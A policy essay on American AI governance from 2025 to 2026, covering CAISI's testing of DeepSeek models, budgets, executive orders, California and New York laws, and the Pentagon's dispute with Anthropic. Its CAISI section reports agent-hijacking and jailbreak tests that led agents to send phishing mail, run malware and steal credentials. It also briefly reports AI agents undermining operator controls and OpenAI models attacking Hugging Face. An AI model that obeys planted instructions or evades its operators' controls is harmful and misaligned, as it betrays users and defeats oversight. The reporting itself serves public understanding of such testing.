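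Concern about loss of control also returned, in a form that fitted the security mandate. In October 2026 the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, issued ten practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they cover AI agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. The practices include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work. They are voluntary, but they extend a mandate written around adversaries to systems that misbehave without an adversary's involvement.

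### Testing DeepSeek

CAISI's work on Chinese models shows the new priorities in practice. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and V3.1. It used 19 benchmarks to compare them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation covered performance, cost, security and censorship.

The most useful tests for safety concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads while acting for a user. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tested a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around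 a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

The other results had more to do with competition. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

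A company deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its email would want to know about the hijacking results, whatever its view of China. The cost comparison is more like buying advice, and repeating propaganda doesn't make a model more likely to help someone build a weapon. CAISI combined these results in one report, which made it easy to read a safety finding as a sales argument. It also had an incentive to favor American models, because its political superiors wanted them to win customers. The numbers may still be right, but outside researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone treated the results as a neutral ranking, and that is harder because some of the benchmarks were private.

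CAISI had begun its work on hijacking under its old name. According to NIST, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented files, and published its first experiments in January 2025. It later built an automated evolutionary search for effective attacks, which keeps and varies the attempts that work best. The search measures how much effort an attacker needs, which is more informative than testing a fixed list of attacks that a developer can train a model to resist. According to the slides, Chinese models were much more vulnerable to the attacks it found. The same tool can find weaknesses in American models, so funding motivated by interest in China supported methods with wider uses.

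CAISI went on evaluating Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST announced.

### The budget and the staff

Press reports of the centre's budget differ only in what they include. Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a total of about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies.

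The comparisons with Britain are consistent too. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the centre's funding, or just under $90 million if the centre has $15 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the centre's regular $10 million and says this is about one-eighth of the British budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. Britain thus spends about $80–90 million a year on its institute, although it has far fewer frontier developers than the United States. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. NIST's description of the centre lists its duties but not its headcount or budget.

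The appropriation stayed flat when the institute became CAISI. The centre had dropped a name the administration disliked and begun evaluating Chinese models, yet its only extra support in 2025 and 2026 was a temporary loan. If security framing were good at attracting money, the centre should have received much more.

Congress may provide more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount. He offered an amendment to provide it but then withdrew the amendment. According to FedScoop, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer's sources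 blame a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that the centre could use more resources, mainly because technology companies pay experts so much more than the government does. That same week, OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Obernolte called the attack a loss of control and said it showed how urgent the centre's work was. His best evidence for a larger budget was an American company's accident that did not involve China.

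### Authority without the testers

No law requires developers to give the centre their models or act on its findings, but its voluntary agreements can still provide valuable access. The March 2026 slides describe privileged access before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and permission to break the usual terms of service while looking for weaknesses. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. This could give companies some commercial reason to act on the centre's findings, but only if they want to sell to the government.

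When the administration did use compulsory powers, in June 2026, CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little influence on either the restriction or its removal. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the controls took it offline. Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic.

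Trump's order of 2 June on frontier models also gave the leading roles to other agencies. It assigned the design of the voluntary testing framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), they only had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The order also lets participating companies work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model, but sets no criteria for the choice. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) calls the order the Trump administration's first action to directly confront the security risks of advanced models. Security framing therefore increased the government's authority over frontier AI, but most of the increase went to agencies other than the one with the testing staff.

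Political interference further weakened the centre. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

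Yet NIST still displays the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either the ban came late in the month or it did not apply to Chinese models. If it did not apply to them, the American government tells the public more about the weaknesses of Chinese AI than about those of American AI.

The White House then sought more direct control. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the change was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

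Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because its tests counted for little in June, when it was further from the president. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass technology companies. Outsiders would struggle to detect this while the centre publishes so little. The most direct safeguard would be to resume publishing the assessments, with dangerous details removed, so that other experts could see whether officials were ignoring the findings.

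### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows his order of 29 September, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* points out that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so a system needs no new abilities to be called "super intelligence".

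Clayton chairs the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Federal Trade Commission official Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, as vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect Americans' interests, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

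According to press reports, the charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biosecurity. This scope is broader than an intelligence chief's leadership might suggest. The reports say the charter also raises the possibility of a law requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a law would restore some of the compulsory reporting that ended when Biden's order did, and would cover incidents that the order did not specifically mention.

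The Force has 120 days to write a report, which must also consider civil liberties and the harm that excessive regulation could do. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force appears to have published nothing by late November 2026. It can recommend rules but cannot issue them itself, and Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint is hard to answer, because a president who created the Force by announcement can dissolve it the same way.

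The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has more immediate power, because its members can bring criminal and civil cases. The department created it in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division also take part.

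*The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, lists the task force's duties as coordinating investigations and lawsuits involving AI, recommending enforcement priorities, working with Clayton's Force, writing guidance for prosecutors, and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's main targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open investigations or file charges, which could slow them down.

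The new task force also absorbed the staff and cases of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which the department formed in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered an obstacle to American dominance. The same officials will therefore pursue foreign spies who steal AI technology and challenge state laws that regulate AI. Security framing has brought legal authority here, but some of that authority may be used against safety rules.

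### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think that security framing damages safety work more fundamentally. Their argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* begins with risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone must act and below which society may accept the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but the public and its representatives should decide whether that is often enough to forbid the reactor.

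They take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He proposed it during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they consider the race with China a poor excuse for dropping strict standards today.

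Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One looks mainly at the total damage to society. The other gives extra weight to serious harm to a single person, so one person disabled for a year counts as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. He thought autocracies and armies relied too heavily on the first, while democracies used a mixture. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that arms-race arguments push AI policy towards looking mainly at total damage. Officials can then excuse harm to particular soldiers or civilians as necessary for national advantage.

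No government or international body has agreed on thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West accuse companies and "AI safety" organisations of setting their own. They say these groups have also borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from engineering and weakened their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so a good score on a set of tests cannot show whether it is safe enough to help choose military targets. If armed forces adopt such models anyway, enemies can exploit their faults, and rushing to beat China leaves the United States weaker.

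This argument is persuasive about military systems. It is less clear that thresholds for frontier models in general have fallen, since Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that nobody has agreed on any. Their history of nuclear safety is also rather generous. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of favouring the industry. Strict thresholds came out of a long political fight as well as public deliberation.

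Events in 2026 have strengthened Khlaaf and Myers West's point about who decides. Under the June order, the NSA director applies a secret threshold to decide which models need special attention. The people setting the threshold are now public officials, as they would want, but the public cannot see what those officials have decided. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter calling for discretion and secrecy pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

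The best reply is that civilian testers cannot do the job alone. A tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is useful, and the government keeps most of that knowledge classified. A detailed public report on a model's most dangerous answers could also serve as instructions. Security agencies have staff with clearances, secure computers and knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

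They also have political support. The administration had promised to free companies from regulation, but it began asking for early access to models after seeing how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. A warning about consumer protection would probably not have had the same effect. People who want the government to test frontier models at all might reasonably accept some secrecy in exchange.

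This reply is strong for nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, where secrecy protects information that could do harm. It is much weaker for questions about whether an AI agent follows its operator's instructions or whether a company reports accidents honestly. Outsiders can study those questions without learning how to make a weapon, and mistakes are easier to find when more of them check the work.

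Britain's AI institute combines civilian status with ties to the intelligence services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, as interim director. Like CAISI, it cannot regulate companies. But Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have found some that the companies did not publish. Even so, a civilian institute with a proper budget and good relations with the intelligence services can evidently test American models, and the public can learn some of the results.

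## How has the race argument been used against American safety rules?

In 2024 California came close to requiring developers to guard against catastrophic harm before releasing their most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed both houses of the legislature comfortably in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these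 rules.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, paid for a website warning Californians that it would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate AI because it mattered so much to competitiveness and national security. Other critics had different concerns, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought the bill would hurt university research and open models because developers might be held responsible for what strangers did with a model they had given away.

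Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, so it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for trivial tasks. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation. That last concern overlaps with the race argument, but it could apply equally to losing companies to another state, such as Texas, as to losing them to China.

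Concern about China may have mattered more in private than the message suggests, but the public record shows only that opponents used the argument and got the result they wanted. Legislators had passed the bill despite hearing the same warnings.

### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

The argument became federal policy in January 2025. Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new goal of sustaining American "global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

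David Sacks said that DeepSeek's success justified revoking Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The complaint was weak, since the order had only made a few developers report to the government. China had imposed binding rules on public generative AI services in 2023. The law professor Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months.

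The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports some safety work, despite its opening talk of a race. It calls for removing regulations, building data centres faster and exporting American AI, but it also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and treats this as a problem for defence. It therefore recommends research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It says the government should evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prepare for AI incidents. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, to make it harder to order the parts of a dangerous virus.

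Almost all of this is work that the government does itself, funds or attaches to its grants. The plan contains very little that would limit what a private developer may release. Supporters of the race argument could consistently accept it, since research on reliable models might help the United States win. Agencies may not have carried out all of these recommendations. CAISI, for example, was assigned several jobs in the plan but got no increase in its regular budget.

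### Overriding the states

Opponents of regulation had few federal rules to remove, so they targeted state rules, which federal law can override, or "pre-empt". In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Announcing a hearing earlier that month, Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

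In its March 2025 comments on the forthcoming action plan, OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken the economy and "undermine" national security. It proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws. Google also asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws on frontier models. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

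Some of the arguments in this campaign are older than the technology they were used to defend. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes for the hearing also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument doesn't depend much on the details of AI, since it can also be used to defend a social network against an antitrust case.

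Yet the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on imitations of musicians' voices. These interests were easier for voters to see than the race with China. Supporters of pre-emption tried again in December by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but failed again.

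Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state rules but spare those on child safety.

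He gave national security as the general reason for the order, but the only state law he criticised by name was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. He complained that it might force models to give false answers. That complaint is about domestic politics and has little to do with China, and it is hard to see how a rule about biased hiring software would decide a military contest.

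An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and few federal statutes address AI. In November 2026 the department's new Super Intelligence Task Force was still taking over that work, which suggests that Congress had not yet overridden the states. Blackburn now proposes a single federal rulebook that includes safety duties, which is better for supporters of regulation than a moratorium with nothing in its place.

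Industry also spent money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). Transformer reports that the group raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta set up two more super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. These sums indicate what companies expect to gain from elections, but they don't measure whether talk of China changes any votes.

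### Does deregulation buy a lead?

Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security. He sets aside whether China is really racing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help even if it were. Dropping them would help only if the rules slowed developers enough to matter, a burst of speed from deregulation produced a lasting lead, and reaching the frontier first added more security than careless deployment took away.

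On the lasting lead, he notes that in January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. By February 2025 the difference was 1.7%. Yet by his figures the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

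Abiri attributes the catch-up to how AI spreads. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in under two years. Developers publish many of their models, hackers steal secrets, and researchers take what they know to new employers. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, a country that gives up safety rules to get it accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

These figures probably exaggerate how completely China caught up. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not skill at hacking or weapons design. Abiri also cites a gap that shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But once the best models get nearly everything right, the gap between their scores has to shrink whether or not they are equally capable. The data also end in early 2025. They are good evidence that a lead in ordinary chatbots is hard to keep, but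 weaker evidence about military capabilities.

Abiri faces a problem here too, because if dangerous capabilities reach everyone within months, an American rule can't keep them out of the world for long either. A terrorist could wait for an open Chinese model. To answer this, Abiri would have to rely on protections that work whoever built the model, and he lists one, the screening of DNA orders. A rule that American models be tested before release is harder to defend this way, although it would at least give people time to prepare.

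Abiri's security argument covers three periods, which he takes from testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In the near term, deregulation leaves countries open to cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. After that, models could help small groups make biological weapons that only state laboratories could make before. In the long run, developers might rush to release systems they cannot control. In each case, the country that removed its safeguards is among the victims. These are persuasive examples of how a country could win the race and still end up less secure, but the argument depends on rules that would actually prevent these harms, and Abiri spends less time on how well they would work.

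### When a delay could matter

Abiri is least convincing when he argues that well-designed rules often speed innovation. Much of his evidence comes from other industries. For example, British financial companies in a supervised testing scheme got to market 40% faster than under the normal procedure, but a regulator that chooses which companies to admit may simply choose good ones. He also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI regulation, although the survey asked about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

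His example of American drug approval is better. In 1992 Congress let the regulator charge companies fees, and in return the regulator worked to deadlines. The median review fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period, while the number of approvals rose. So a strict check can be fairly quick if somebody pays for enough reviewers, a condition that American AI testing meets poorly at present.

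He concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and some stopped offering mortgages. A similar burden on AI might leave the field to the few companies that can afford lawyers, which people who worry about those companies' power would not want.

The best case against delay holds even if American leads are short. Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models that find flaws in software. It can use those months to fix the software in hospitals and power stations before an enemy has a comparable tool. A 90-day review would use up half of that time, and a 30-day review a sixth. The shorter the lead, the more each month matters. Supporters of safety rules have reasoned similarly. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national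 security, but also that pausing American development would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

The strength of the race argument against a rule depends on what the rule delays. While officials test a model, its developer can keep training the next one, and can let only the people who defend hospitals and power stations use the model under review. The Trump administration's own testing framework gives "trusted partners" roughly this kind of early access. If a rule delays only general release, customers wait and the company loses sales, but the country keeps most of the benefit of being ahead. It would lose much more of that benefit under a limit on training or a review with no deadline. The race argument is therefore a good reason to set deadlines and hire testers, but a rather bad reason to have no test.

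Publishing a safety plan causes little delay. Nobody has shown that writing one shortens the lead of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars by even a week.

### Laws that passed anyway

The race argument does not reliably defeat regulation. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Opponents could make the race argument more easily than in 2024, because DeepSeek had since alarmed Washington, Trump had published a plan for global dominance, and the House had voted to forbid state rules. Between the veto and the signing, the bill changed much more than Newsom's view of China did.

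Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
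| Outside audit | Every year | None required | None required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | Yes, through the courts | No | No |

Both laws put their main duties on large companies that develop frontier models. SB 53 sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for companies of that size. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

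The sponsors answered the China objection mostly through the design of the bills. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, so opponents can't say that the law will stifle small competitors. Most of the large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the law requires them to continue a practice that evidently hadn't made them fall behind. SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state has recognised, which reduces conflict between state and federal rules. It includes plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, so the safety law would also add to the state's capacity to build AI. When he signed it, Newsom said that California could protect communities while its AI industry continued to thrive.

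In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a different solution in SB 813. As introduced, the bill would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models as acceptably safe, and a developer with a certificate could use it as a defence if sued over harm from the model. This would give companies a reason to want oversight, but certifiers would have a reason to be lenient because developers would choose among them.

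The laws that both governors signed are limited, though. They make developers disclose what they do, but neither lets the state stop a release, which was the part of SB 1047 that could have slowed a company down. The race argument may be why disclosure rules passed and that power did not, but Newsom's own objections and the companies' dislike of being sued would also explain it. No state has proposed a strict law without someone mentioning China, so there is no case to compare.

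Federal bills on reporting AI incidents have done worse, even though their sponsors defended them on security grounds. In 2024 Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer proposed adding flaws in AI systems to the government's database of software vulnerabilities. The House science committee approved the bill, but it went no further. A similar Senate bill by Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, which would also have set up a register of AI security incidents, failed in the same Congress. Both proposals were modest and would hardly have slowed anyone. Most bills in Congress fail, and these may have lacked a powerful enough backer. In autumn 2026, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentioned a narrower bill before the Senate, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

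### The Pentagon against Anthropic's limits

Developers also restrict their own models, and in 2026 the American government treated Anthropic's restrictions as a threat to national security. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would kill without human direction.

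The Pentagon had accepted these terms for some time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits or see how the military was using Claude.

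In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the country, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits.

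After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously reserved the supply-chain label for foreign adversaries.

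The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. Lin (2026) made clear that the Pentagon could still replace Claude with another company's AI. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after taking two of the three measures. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

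The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Right after the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". The government was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

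The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the harm to Anthropic was "relatively contained", whereas suspending the designation would mean judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

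Much of the difference comes from the statutes' wording. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could interfere with operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again. The case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a risk.

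The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted against Anthropic. Lin thought the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the ban. The majority in Washington thought the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that soldiers need to know a tool will work when they use it, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide which lawful operations the army may carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepted that courts should review security claims but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates. The argument justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic never contested, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors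 to use Claude in their other business.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If such training can make a supplier a security risk, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to do less of it. Anthropic told the court that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA. The Pentagon would still have to decide to use the power, and it has little reason to object to refusals it also wants.

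Congress might narrow the government's power to designate American companies as supply-chain risks. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that the next defence spending bill contained language to stop the government from using that power against a company for declining contract terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the company. According to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, supporters argued in their briefs that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, so this time the race argument favoured a developer's limits. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing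 Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

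## Does China's idea of security support AI safety or limit it?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and people use it for seat belts, computer networks and national borders. It would therefore be hard to do in Chinese what the Trump administration did when it took "safety" out of the name of its AI testing centre and kept the security work. When Chinese regulators demand AI *anquan*, they may want models that behave reliably, systems that hackers cannot break into, or chatbots that do not spread forbidden political ideas, and often they want all three.

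China's idea of security could help AI safety measures, because anyone who proposes one can invoke the authority of the security state. But officials could satisfy a demand for *anquan* (which means both "safety" and "security") by censoring chatbots, without addressing more dangerous problems.

### Xi Jinping's broad view of security

Xi Jinping introduced his "holistic national security concept" in April 2014. It began with eleven fields of security, including the military, the economy, culture, technology and ecology, and officials later added more, among them data and AI. Political security, which mainly means keeping the Communist Party in power, ranks above the rest. The 2015 National Security Law is just as broad, defining national security as the relative absence of danger to the state's political power, sovereignty and territory, and to people's welfare and the country's development.

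Securitization theory contrasts ordinary politics with exceptional measures, so it doesn't fit this doctrine well. A Chinese official who calls something a security issue may only be adding it to a long list of such issues. Officials can regulate AI on security grounds without declaring an emergency, but the security label alone doesn't show that leaders think a problem is urgent.

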